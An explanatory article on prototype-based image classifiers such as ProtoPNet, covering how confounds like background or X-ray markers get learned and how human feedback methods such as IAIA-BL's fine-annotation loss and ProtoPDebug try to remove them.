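# Human feedback on prototypes for removing confounds from prototype networks

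## How a prototype network works and how a confound gets into it

A prototype network is an image classifier that scores each class by how closely parts of an image match stored examples, called prototypes. Each prototype usually represents a patch of a training image, so a person can look at it and see what it shows, such as the red head of a woodpecker. Some prototypes instead show a confound, such as the foliage behind the bird or a letter printed on an X-ray. A confound is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. A classifier that relies on one makes mistakes when that correlation no longer holds.

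People can see the prototypes, so they can object to them. Since 2021, several research groups have built methods that collect these objections and use them to retrain or edit the network. Researchers still disagree about whether people recognise a confounded prototype (one that responds mainly to a confound) when they see it, and whether acting on their judgement removes the confound from the model.

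Most of this work builds on ProtoPNet ("prototypical part network"), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That* with a classifier for 200 species of bird. Ordinary image classifiers give no reasons for their answers, and the heatmaps that researchers draw afterwards may not reflect how the classifier reached its answer. ProtoPNet produces its answer by comparing the image with prototypes, so the comparison is part of the classification itself. With six different underlying networks, it classified between 76% and 80% of cropped test photographs correctly, at most 3.5 percentage points below the same network without prototypes.

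### From an image to a class score

The first component is the backbone, a neural network that turns the image into a grid of features. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a bird, the grid has 7 by 7 cells, and each cell holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers that roughly describe what that part of the picture contains. Chen and colleagues took their backbones from standard networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

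A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length as a cell. The network measures the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 cells, and turns each distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. The 49 scores form the prototype's activation map. Enlarging this map to the size of the photograph produces a heatmap that shows where the image matches the prototype, but not whether the match is due to colour or shape. The network passes on only the highest of the 49 scores, so it doesn't matter where in the picture the match is or how poorly the other 48 cells fit.

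The network's last layer combines the similarity scores into a prediction. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, 2,000 in all, and each prototype has a last-layer weight for every class, which sets how much a match counts for or against that class. The weights usually start at 1 for the prototype's own class and −0.5 for all others. The network multiplies each similarity by its weight, adds up the results for each class, and converts the totals into probabilities. In one of their examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against one of its wing, and these scores helped the network classify the photograph correctly.

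The formula is steep near zero, so close matches score much higher than loose ones. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match (d² = 0) scores 9.21, a good one (d² = 0.01) scores 4.61 and a loose one (d² = 1) scores 0.69. A wing looks different in every photograph because the bird turns, folds it or flies into shadow, but a confound such as a coloured square pasted in by software looks nearly the same each time. If a blue square appears only in one species' photographs, a prototype for the square can score thirteen times as much as a loosely matching prototype for the wing, and the two have equal weight in the sum.

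*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example in which every training photograph of the Crested Auklet, a small seabird, contains a blue square. Suppose each species has two prototypes, and the auklet's are the blue square and a wing. A photograph of a Laysan Albatross matches both albatross prototypes well (d² = 0.01) and the auklet's wing loosely (d² = 1); these distances are invented. The table gives the scores for that photograph with and without a blue square in the corner, using the starting weights.

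| | Albatross, no square | Same photograph with square |
|---|---|---|
| Auklet prototype: blue square | 0.69 | 9.21 |
| Auklet prototype: wing | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Albatross prototype: head | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Albatross prototype: wing | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| **Total for auklet** | −3.22 | 5.30 |
| **Total for albatross** | 8.52 | 4.26 |

The bird is the same in both columns. The square adds 8.52 points to the auklet's total and, through the weight of −0.5, subtracts 4.26 from the albatross's. Even with the negative weights at zero, the auklet would score higher, 9.90 to 9.21. The opposite error also happens, because an auklet photographed without a square loses most of the evidence its class has come to depend on.

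### Why training favours the confound

Training has three stages. In the first, an optimiser adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the last-layer weights stay fixed. It minimises the usual penalty for wrong answers plus two further terms:

- The **clustering loss** takes each training image, finds the smallest squared distance between any of its cells and any prototype of its own class, and averages these distances over the training set. Minimising it gives every image at least one patch that lies close to a prototype of the right class.
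- The **separation loss** does the same calculation with the prototypes of all the other classes and reverses the sign. Minimising it pushes patches away from prototypes of the wrong class.

Up to this point a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached, so a person has nothing to inspect. The second stage, which Chen and colleagues call projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from any training image of the same class, and that image becomes the prototype's source photograph. To display the prototype, software enlarges the activation map for that photograph and cuts out the smallest rectangle around the 5% of pixels that match most strongly. Chen and colleagues prove that the replacement leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class had a large enough lead.

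The third stage refits only the last-layer weights, with a penalty that shrinks the −0.5s towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to depend less on reasoning by elimination, where it assigns a bird to one species because the bird does not resemble another.

Nothing in these stages distinguishes a bird from its surroundings. The network receives images and labels, and the two extra losses favour any patch that occurs in every image of one class and in no image of the others. The blue square is such a patch, but the auklet's wing is not, because some photographs hide it and other seabirds have similar wings. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example in which half the images of a class contain a green circle, the other half contain a pink triangle, and all of them contain a confounding yellow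 square. The network can get every training image right with one prototype for the square, whereas without using the square it needs one for the circle and another for the triangle.

Ordinary networks have the same tendency, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects several explanations. Training tends to favour features that are easier to learn or less noisy, and in a given dataset the irrelevant feature may predict the label better than the relevant one. Very large networks can make the problem worse because they can memorise the few training images that lack the confound, which removes the need to learn the relevant features.

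Chen and colleagues found that when a prototype's nearest training patches come from several different classes, it usually shows background, and they remove such prototypes automatically. This works for background that many classes share, but it should not work for a confound such as branches that appear behind only one species, because the nearest patches will all come from that species, as they do for a good prototype. *Part-Prototypes Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) describes a later design, ProtoPool, which subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest similarity. A prototype that matches an expanse of sky evenly therefore scores low, but one that matches a small coloured square would score about as well as before, because the square differs from everything around it.

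### What counts as a confound

The same problem has several names, including "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading its questioners' faces. In causal inference, "confounder" has a narrower meaning, a common cause of two other things, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping the word for that. Papers on prototype networks tend to use it loosely for the irrelevant feature itself.

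Whether a feature is a confound depends on the task. The water behind a duck is a confound if the aim is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy, but it is the relevant feature if the aim is to sort photographs by habitat. The training data look the same in both cases, so human feedback is needed from someone who knows what the labels mean and can decide which features are irrelevant.

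The survey also separates confounds by origin. Some come from real patterns in the world. For example, ducks spend more time on water than sparrows do, and even a perfectly representative set of photographs would show this. Others come from how the data was assembled, for example when all the waterbird photographs happen to be by one photographer who signs every picture.

Background in bird photographs is mostly of the first kind. Bontempelli and colleagues chose five species for which background had an especially large effect on a prototype network's answers, and trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on them with two prototypes per species. They found prototypes for branches in two of the species and for sky in a third. Nobody had added confounds to these photographs, which come from the standard benchmark Chen and colleagues used when they introduced the method.

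Text and markers on chest X-rays are the best-known case of the second kind. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease from a chest X-ray. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the typical set-up. The 408 positive images came from a public repository of figures gathered from scientific papers and other web sources, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Anything that differed between the two sources was therefore associated with the diagnosis. In an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek calls this worst-case confounding and says the usual techniques for reducing such associations fail when the association is perfect.

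Heatmaps for the trained networks often highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows and other annotations, and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to test whether such features affected the predictions. Swapping the side markers between a negative and a positive X-ray raised the negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds about a million times, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. I think this is stronger evidence than the heatmaps because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect, although the figures come from individual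 images.

Those were ordinary networks, but Bontempelli and colleagues later trained a prototype network on the same X-rays, and it learned confounded prototypes too. The problem continued after the pandemic's first year. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names confounds such as positioning and text as a major reason so few of the COVID-19 imaging models were fit for clinical use.

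A third case comes from ISIC, a public collection of skin-cancer images. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) note in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* that half of its images of benign lesions contain coloured calibration patches, while none of its images of malignant lesions do.

All of these confounds occupy a definite spot in the image, which suits a method that displays patches. Other confounds affect the whole image. For example, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that in COVIDx, an early public collection of chest X-rays, positive and negative images differ in sharpness and contrast. A person looking at a patch of slightly blurred lung would have little reason to object to it.

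### Three places where a confound can sit

A confound can sit in the backbone's features, in a prototype, or in a last-layer weight, and the correction methods differ in which of these they act on.

The last-layer weight is the easiest to change. In their 2021 framework, Bontempelli and colleagues treat faults in the weights separately from faults in the prototypes. If the network already has good prototypes for head and wing, and the only fault is that a watermark prototype also counts towards the score, correcting the weights is enough. Setting the watermark prototype's weight to zero removes its contribution to the score without changing the prototype or the backbone.

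If the good prototypes are missing, changing the weights won't supply them, so the prototypes themselves have to change. That means retraining with a penalty for matching the confound. Retraining usually changes the backbone too, since the optimiser adjusts both together.

The backbone is the hardest part to inspect because its features have no pictures attached. A confound can affect the answer only through a prototype, so a backbone that still represents blue squares does no harm as long as no prototype responds to them. But the backbone still holds that information, and later training can move a prototype towards it.

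*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* measures how far a confound reaches into the backbones of ordinary classifiers. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided four kinds of network into six blocks of layers each and trained copies side by side, with some blocks learning from images that contained a confound and the rest from images in which it predicted nothing. The confounds were a faint digit in the corner of the image, the background behind a bird, and a link between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces. No single block accounted for all of the damage. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the confound, and later layers mostly by losing features that would have worked without it. If the same holds for prototype networks, which use similar backbones, removing the square may not be enough, because the network may also represent the wing poorly.

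### Why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal a confound

Developers normally test a classifier on images held back from training. These images come from the same source as the training images, so they contain the same confounds, attached to the same labels. A network that recognises auklets by their blue squares therefore classifies the held-back auklets correctly too. It can be as accurate as a network that recognises the bird, or more accurate, because the square is a more reliable cue.

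DeGrave and colleagues trained networks that did very well on held-back X-rays from the original sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. To check some other explanations, they tried simpler networks and a stricter labelling that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it. Performance dropped just as much in both cases. They then trained networks on the Spanish images, which they had expected to be safer because the positives and negatives came from the same region. Those networks did well on Spanish images but badly on the others.

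A drop in performance at a new hospital is good evidence of a confound, but the lack of a drop is only weak evidence against one, because the new hospital may share the confound. For example, the difference in patient positioning appeared in both collections that DeGrave and colleagues used, so part of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may also have come from positioning. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease.

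The more direct check is a clean test set, meaning test images in which the confound is absent or no longer goes with the label. There are a few ways to make one:

- **Leave the confound out.** Bontempelli and colleagues pasted coloured squares into the training photographs of three bird species and put none in the test photographs.
- **Shuffle it.** To find the species that depended most on background, they exchanged backgrounds between classes and looked at which species the network then got wrong. Tsoy and Konstantinov similarly gave each clean image a random digit or background.
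- **Insert it where it does not belong**, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers.

On test images without the coloured squares, a network that recognises the square and a network that recognises the auklet give different answers, and the difference in accuracy measures how much the first network relied on the square. But people can only remove a confound they know about. A test set without coloured squares still shows seabirds against the sea, so a network can still use the background to recognise them.

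## Marking the relevant pixels: radiologists' annotations in mammography

A radiologist can mark the relevant part of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, by outlining the tumour. Everything outside the outline then counts as irrelevant, including confounds that nobody has noticed. A person who instead lists what the network should ignore has to know about each confound.

Markings on individual images are called pixel-level annotations. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) used them to train a prototype network for mammograms. Their argument starts from a shortage of data. When a network learns the wrong thing from everyday photographs, developers can often collect more, but annotated mammograms are scarce and the specialists who can make the annotations are expensive.

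Barnett and colleagues had first tried an ordinary ProtoPNet. It did well on held-back images, but some of its prototypes for spiky tumours showed healthy tissue, and the network counted similarity to that tissue as evidence of a spiky tumour. The researchers also worried about confounds that are harder to see, such as the type of X-ray machine or the density of the breast, which can reveal a patient's age.

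### Penalising reliance on irrelevant pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had already worked out a general recipe for ordinary classifiers. A person marks the pixels that should not matter. For each marked pixel, software calculates the input gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Training then minimises this sum, plus a routine term that keeps the network's weights small:

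penalty for wrong answers + λ × (sum of squared gradients at the marked pixels)

The number λ sets the weight of the second part. Images without markings add nothing to that part, so people don't have to annotate the whole dataset.

Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients at relevant pixels because a network that is already confident in its prediction should barely react to small changes, even at those pixels, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, since people's markings can be imprecise.

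To test the method, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. Without the squares, the network classified 96% of test images correctly. With them, it classified 99.6% of training images correctly but only 55% of test images. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to its level without the squares. This is good evidence that the penalty can remove a confound from a small network when the markings cover the confound exactly in every training image.

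Accuracy on held-out images is a poor guide to choosing λ when those images contain the same confound. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms of the sum are about equal. In their tests, accuracy on clean images was highest in that range, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

### Classifying the edges of breast masses

IAIA-BL, short for "interpretable AI algorithm for breast lesions", classifies the margin of a breast mass, meaning its edge. It covers three margin types from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary that radiologists use to report on mammograms:

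- **Circumscribed** margins are clearly defined.
- **Indistinct** margins are blurred.
- **Spiculated** margins have spikes, or spicules, and are a common sign of invasive cancer.

Barnett and colleagues could have trained the network to predict cancer directly, but they argue that a prediction alone would be of little use to a doctor. Doctors recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being malignant, so an estimate of 5% has the same practical effect as one of 95%. By contrast, a radiologist can check a claim about a lesion's margin by looking at the margin.

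The network then estimates malignancy from its three margin scores alone. It multiplies the circumscribed score by −16, the indistinct score by −10 and the spiculated score by 6, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. Barnett and colleagues fitted these weights after training the margin classifier, so the malignancy labels could not influence the prototypes.

The data consisted of 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. Radiologists drew a rectangle around each mass, and one of them labelled all the margins. Biopsies showed which masses were malignant. Barnett and colleagues dropped the 579 masses whose margins were obscured and 41 of a rare type. That left 516 images, and they set aside 78 of these for testing.

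Cropping out the surrounding tissue is the simplest way to keep a network from using it. In a preliminary experiment on a public collection of mammograms, Barnett and colleagues compared images cropped to the rectangle with images that included an extra 100 pixels on each side. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For telling spiculated margins from the rest, the AUROC was 0.80 with the extra tissue and 0.64 without it, possibly because the rectangles were too tight to show the margin properly. They therefore kept the surrounding tissue and looked for another way to stop prototypes from matching it.

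A radiologist on the team then annotated 30 images in detail, circling the most informative parts of each margin and drawing a line along the rest. The other training images had only the rectangles.

### The fine-annotation loss

Barnett and colleagues added one term, the fine-annotation loss, to the losses that ProtoPNet already minimises. Ross and colleagues had penalised gradients, which have to be worked out separately from the prediction. In a prototype network, the activation map is already part of the prediction, so the new term penalises the map itself:

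fine-annotation loss = Σ over annotated images [ Σ over same-class prototypes ‖m ⊙ a‖ + Σ over other-class prototypes ‖a‖ ]

Here *a* is a prototype's activation map for the image, and *m* is a mask made from the radiologist's markings, with 0 at relevant pixels and 1 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two pixel by pixel, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared values.

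The first sum covers prototypes of the same class as the image. Suppose an image of a spiculated mass has only four pixels, and the radiologist has marked the last two as irrelevant. The mask is then (0, 0, 1, 1). If a spiculated prototype's activations are (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6), multiplying them by the mask pixel by pixel gives (0, 0, 0.1, 0.6), and the penalty is √(0.1² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.61.

Nearly all of this penalty comes from the last pixel, because squaring gives large values more weight. Halving the 0.6 would cut the penalty to 0.32, while removing the 0.1 would only lower it to 0.60. Training therefore mainly reduces the strongest matches in the wrong place.

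The 0.9 in the relevant area does not reduce the penalty. A prototype that matched nothing would have almost no penalty, but ProtoPNet's clustering loss discourages this.

The second sum covers prototypes of the other classes and uses no mask, so it penalises a match anywhere in the image. If the prototype in the example were circumscribed, all four activations would count and the penalty would be √1.22 ≈ 1.10. This term is meant to keep each class's prototypes away from features that other classes share.

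For images that have only a rectangle, the same loss penalises activation outside the rectangle. The loss applies in the first stage of training, so it changes both the backbone and the prototypes.

IAIA-BL also scores a match by averaging the nine highest of the 196 similarity scores on its backbone's 14 by 14 grid, about the top 5%, whereas ProtoPNet uses only the highest. This top-k average pooling suits a margin, which runs all the way round a mass, and Barnett and colleagues found that it improved classification.

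### Measuring where prototypes look

Barnett and colleagues introduced a measure called activation precision to check whether prototypes matched the right part of the image. They take the 5% of pixels where a prototype's activation is highest and calculate what share lies inside the region the radiologist marked as relevant.

The earlier example has only four pixels, too few for a top 5%, so we use the top half. The two highest activations are 0.9, which is in the relevant area, and 0.6, which is not, so the activation precision is 0.5. If training lowered the 0.6 to 0.15, the top two would be 0.9 and 0.2, both in the relevant area, and the activation precision would be 1.

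A prototype can score 1 without covering the whole margin. Barnett and colleagues intended this, because a prototype may rightly respond to a single spicule. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024), a later evaluation of three other models, also uses measures of overlap, which account for the parts of a region that the prototypes miss.

Barnett and colleagues compared IAIA-BL with the original ProtoPNet, trained without the fine-annotation loss, and with VGG-16, a standard black-box network. VGG-16 has no prototypes, so they calculated its activation precision from heatmaps made by two common methods, which is why the table gives two figures for it. The lesion-scale figures count everything inside the lesion area as relevant, while the fine-scale figures count only the detailed markings of the margin.

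| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin classification (AUROC) | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Activation precision, lesion scale | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 and 0.53 |
| Activation precision, fine scale | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 and 0.24 |

With only 78 test images, the differences in classification are within the margin of error. The difference in lesion-scale precision is far larger, with about half of ProtoPNet's strongest activation falling outside the lesion, compared with 6% for IAIA-BL.

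The fine-scale result is much less impressive, since 59% of IAIA-BL's strongest activation still missed the marked margin. The coarse grid may be part of the reason, because each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of the image and may be wider than the line the radiologist drew.

IAIA-BL predicted malignancy with an AUROC of 0.84, and VGG-16 with 0.87. Radiologists who estimated the probability of cancer for the same masses reached 0.91. Barnett and colleagues point out that VGG-16 may have inferred patients' ages from the density of the healthy tissue, which would help it predict cancer but provide no information about the mass.

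The annotations' contribution is hard to judge from the table, because ProtoPNet lacked the new scoring rule as well as the new loss. The closest thing to a separate test is a set of tuning runs in which Barnett and colleagues varied the strength of the loss. Networks trained without the loss had lower activation precision than those trained at the final strength, but they were among the best at classifying margins. Doubling the final strength made classification worse. Barnett and colleagues write that the loss improves both performance and explanations, but these runs clearly support only the claim about explanations.

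Five years later, several of the same researchers extended the method from three margin types to all five in BI-RADS (Kim, Barnett and colleagues, 2026, *Fine Annotation Loss and Top-k Analysis in Interpretable Models*). This brought back the obscured masses that made up half of the original dataset. The researchers also evaluated how the fine-annotation loss and the top-k rule affect the networks' performance, and describe this as the only in-depth evaluation of the two changes.

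### Prototypes at several scales

IAIA-BL's prototypes often covered more than the margin, and sometimes the entire mass, so the radiologist still had to work out which detail mattered. Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024) tried to make the prototypes more specific in *FPN-IAIA-BL*. FPN stands for "feature pyramid network", a backbone that produces several grids of different fineness for the same image. Here the coarsest grid is 14 by 14 and the finest is 56 by 56, so the smallest cells cover 4 by 4 pixels. The developer assigns each prototype to one grid. For mass margins, the second-finest grid gave the most useful prototypes.

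Yang and colleagues also changed the fine-annotation loss. IAIA-BL penalizes any match between a prototype and an image of another class. In the new version, a radiologist sets coefficients for each pair of prototype class and image class, with separate values for activation inside and outside the marked region, where 1 applies the penalty and 0 removes it.

The radiologist considered it worse for a spiculated prototype to match a circumscribed mass than for a circumscribed prototype to match a spiculated one. This makes sense if margins are often mixed. In one of Barnett and colleagues' examples, the clearly defined left side of an indistinct mass matches the circumscribed prototypes. Penalising this correct match would make the network less likely to recognise clear edges.

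Another addition was a class of images that contain no mass at all, to discourage the network from choosing a margin type by elimination.

The new network classified margins less well than its predecessor, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.95. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a larger design that is harder to train. Their radiologists found the circumscribed and spiculated prototypes convincing, but the indistinct ones often matched tissue outside the lesion. This may be because healthy breast tissue can have soft boundaries, as indistinct margins do. If so, the prototype has learned the right feature but the feature is ambiguous, so more outlines might not help. Yang and colleagues don't report activation precision, so it is unclear whether the finer grids raised it above 0.41.

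### Images from other hospitals

Barnett et al. and Yang et al. trained and tested only on images from Duke, so a confound common to all Duke images would not have lowered their results. Neither group used a clean test set. Barnett et al. suggest trying their loss on data with known confounds as future work.

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, applied the trained IAIA-BL to images from two other sources. Emory University provided 103 images from 58 women, and iCAD, a company that sells cancer detection software, provided 425 images from 207 women. Most of the Duke test images came from GE scanners, while all of Emory's came from Hologic scanners and some of iCAD's came from Siemens scanners.

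| | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margin classification (AUROC)** | | | |
| IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| **Activation precision, lesion scale** | | | |
| IAIA-BL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The iCAD figures cover only spiculated margins, because iCAD had not labelled the other types. The VGG-16 here was retrained because Moffett and colleagues found a bug in the 2021 version.

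IAIA-BL's prototypes kept matching the lesion at both new sites, but the network became much worse at classifying margins. It did no better than chance on indistinct margins at Emory. The two networks trained without outlines did about as badly.

Some of the drop probably comes from the labels. One radiologist labelled every margin in Duke's training and test images, so IAIA-BL was tested against the same person's judgement it had learned from. Several radiologists labelled the margins at the other sites, and radiologists often disagree about margins. Moffett and colleagues therefore trust the malignancy results more, since those labels are based on biopsies. Only two of the iCAD masses were benign, too few for a useful comparison. At Emory, the AUROC for malignancy fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for IAIA-BL, from 0.88 to 0.69 for ProtoPNet and from 0.88 to 0.80 for VGG-16. IAIA-BL lost less than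 ProtoPNet, the prototype network trained without annotations, but slightly more than VGG-16, the black box, and the margins of error are wide.

Moffett and colleagues conclude that confounds in the background cannot explain IAIA-BL's drop, because its prototypes were not looking at the background. That is probably right for prototypes that match a patch of healthy tissue, but there are several reasons for caution:

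- **Looser rectangles.** Emory's radiologists drew their rectangles for clinical use and left more room around the mass. Moffett and colleagues acknowledge that a larger target makes high precision easier, which may explain the perfect score.
- **Wide views.** An activation map shows which cell matched, but a cell's features also depend on pixels around it. In the version of VGG-16 that serves as IAIA-BL's backbone, the sizes of the layers imply that one cell can draw on a square 196 pixels wide, in an image only 224 pixels wide. Pixels near the centre count most, but a cell inside the lesion can still carry information about the tissue outside it.
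- **Confounds that cover the whole image.** No outline can exclude a difference in contrast or sharpness between scanners.

High activation precision is therefore good evidence that the penalty moved the prototypes to where the radiologist wanted them, but much weaker evidence that the network no longer uses confounds. The results from Emory and iCAD give little sign that moving the prototypes made the classifier more reliable elsewhere.

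### The cost of outlines

A drawback of this method is that outlines take a specialist's time and each one applies to a single image. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that outlines are expensive but argue that few are needed. They annotated 30 of their 1,136 images in detail, under 3%. Moffett and colleagues give a lower count for the same network, 15 of the 516 images with the three margin types, or five per type.

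A few outlines can improve how the network handles many images because all images share the same backbone and prototypes. If the penalty moves a prototype away from healthy tissue in one annotated image, the prototype changes for every other image too. Ross and colleagues saw something similar with simple artificial images. They needed about 1,000 annotated examples to make a network switch from one rule to another, but only 50 when they included annotated examples in every small batch of training data. Barnett and colleagues also deliberately mixed detailed annotations into training, combining 10 examples that had them with 75 that had only rectangles.

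They also trained a variant that could take its prototypes only from the images with detailed annotations, so every prototype came from an image that a radiologist had already marked. Its prototypes were less varied, but its AUROC was 0.965, against 0.955 for the comparable version of IAIA-BL.

The figure of 30 excludes the rectangles that radiologists had drawn around every mass, though. The loss used these too, so the high lesion-scale precision may come more from the rectangles than from the detailed outlines. Without the rectangles, 30 images would be a small sample. A marker that appears in 2% of images would be missing from all 30 about 55% of the time, and the network would then never be penalized for matching it.

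Ross and colleagues also tried a method that needed no annotations. They trained a network, found the pixels it relied on most, and trained another with a penalty for relying on those pixels. They repeated this to get a series of networks that used different evidence. An expert could then choose the network that used the best evidence. On the digits with grey squares, the second network was already as accurate as one trained on digits without squares, although some later networks began to use the squares again.

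Feedback on prototypes can also save effort, because one prototype can affect the classification of thousands of images. In later work, Bontempelli and colleagues ask people to judge each prototype as a whole, and compare this method with IAIA-BL's loss on bird photographs.

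## Marking the prototype and retraining the network

ProtoPDebug, a method by Bontempelli and colleagues, collects feedback on what a prototype matches in general rather than on which pixels matter in one photograph. People look at the patches a prototype matches and decide whether the network should forget or keep them, and retraining then applies their decision.

A confound can change a class score only through a prototype, so people who look through the prototypes should find any confound that has an effect. They don't need to know about the blue square beforehand, as long as they recognise it when they see it. One decision also applies to many images, because a blue square is irrelevant in any photograph. Outlining the bird instead would require a new outline for each photograph, and drawing one takes much longer than a click.

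The contrast between outlines and clicks is less sharp than Bontempelli and colleagues suggest, since a few outlines can also change how a network treats other images. A click rules out only what the person saw, so it misses the unnoticed confounds that an outline would cover. The value of a click therefore depends on how far its effect extends beyond the patch on the screen.

### Why deleting the prototype may not be enough

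The simplest response to a confounded prototype is to delete it and retrain the rest of the network. Bontempelli and colleagues show two ways this can fail, using bird photographs with deliberately added coloured squares.

In one network, both of a species' prototypes matched the square. ProtoPNet's losses do not make a class's prototypes differ from each other, so all of them can end up matching a strong confound, and deleting them would leave the species with no prototypes. Bontempelli and colleagues then trained a network with an extra term that pushes the prototypes of a class apart. One prototype still matched the square, and the other matched something neither recognisable nor useful. The square was enough to classify the training photographs, so training did little to make the other prototype match the bird.

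Deleting the square prototype would leave this network with only the useless one, and new last-layer weights can't fix that. Retraining the prototype might fix it, but the training photographs still contain the squares, so the prototype can move to the square. Bontempelli and colleagues call this return of a removed confound a relapse, and they designed ProtoPDebug to prevent it.

### The debugging loop

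ProtoPDebug starts from a trained ProtoPNet and works in rounds:

1. For each prototype, the software finds the training images that match it most strongly and highlights the matching area in each. The bird experiments used five images per prototype, the X-ray experiment ten.
2. A person judges each highlighted area. If it shows a confound, the software cuts out the box that holds 95% of the prototype's activation, or several boxes if the activation falls in separate places. It passes the cut-out through the backbone and stores the resulting features as a forbidden patch.
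3. If the area shows something the network ought to rely on, the person can store it as a valid patch in the same way.
4. Training continues from the current network with two additional losses, which push prototypes away from forbidden patches and pull them towards valid ones.
5. The person inspects the new prototypes, and the loop ends when there are no more confounds to report.

The person can forbid a patch for one class or for all classes. For example, snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf but matters for a class such as "winter", while a scanner artefact is irrelevant to every class.

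In the software that Bontempelli and colleagues published, the person can forbid each patch, remember it, or move on without storing anything. The person also has to cut out the chosen patches by hand and save them in a folder, so the process is less automatic than the outline above suggests.

People judge prototypes, and the software stores the corresponding image patches. A forbidden patch stays on the list even after the prototype it came from changes, and it applies to every prototype of the class. The backbone processes each stored patch without its surroundings, so the patch's features may differ from those of the same spot in the full photograph. The more they differ, the less the patch helps keep the network from relearning the confound.

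### The forgetting and remembering losses

During retraining, the optimiser minimises ProtoPNet's usual losses plus λf times a forgetting loss and λr times a remembering loss:

forgetting loss = (1/v) Σ over classes [ max similarity(p, f) ]

remembering loss = −(1/v) Σ over classes [ min similarity(p, u) ]

Here *v* is the number of classes, *p* runs over the prototypes of a class, *f* over the patches forbidden for that class, and *u* over its valid patches. The similarity is the logarithmic score that ProtoPNet uses to compare prototypes with images.

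Suppose the Crested Auklet has two prototypes. A person has forbidden the blue square and a patch of sea and marked a head and a wing as valid. The table gives invented similarity scores.

| | Blue square (forbidden) | Sea (forbidden) | Head (valid) | Wing (valid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype A | 4.62 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Prototype B | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 4.62 |

The maximum is the highest similarity between any prototype and a forbidden patch, which here is the 4.62 between prototype A and the square. Retraining pushes these two apart. Once their similarity falls below 1.61, prototype B's similarity to the sea becomes the maximum and is penalized instead. If B moved towards the square as A moved away, B's similarity to the square would become the maximum. The penalty therefore applies to whichever prototype takes up the confound, whereas deleting a prototype does not penalize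 the others for doing so.

The minimum is the weakest match with a valid patch, here the 0.22 between prototype A and the wing. Because of the minus sign, minimising the loss raises this score.

The forgetting loss works much like ProtoPNet's separation loss, but it pushes prototypes away from forbidden patches instead of from images of other classes, and it averages over classes instead of images. It can penalize an auklet prototype for matching the blue square, which the separation loss can't do because the square appears only in auklet photographs. That match even lowers the clustering loss.

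Bontempelli and colleagues describe the remembering loss as a counterpart to the clustering loss, which pulls prototypes towards training images of their own class. The clustering loss acts on the closest pair, so one prototype that matches an image well is enough, but the remembering loss acts on the most distant pair and keeps pulling until every prototype resembles every valid patch. In the example, it pulls A towards the wing, which B already matches, and later it would pull both towards the head. If people approve several different parts of the bird, the loss could make the prototypes of a class more alike.

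The new losses also use the similarity score instead of squared distance. The score changes most steeply when the distance is near zero. A small increase in squared distance lowers the penalty about 200 times as much at d² = 0.01 as at d² = 1, so retraining acts mainly on close matches.

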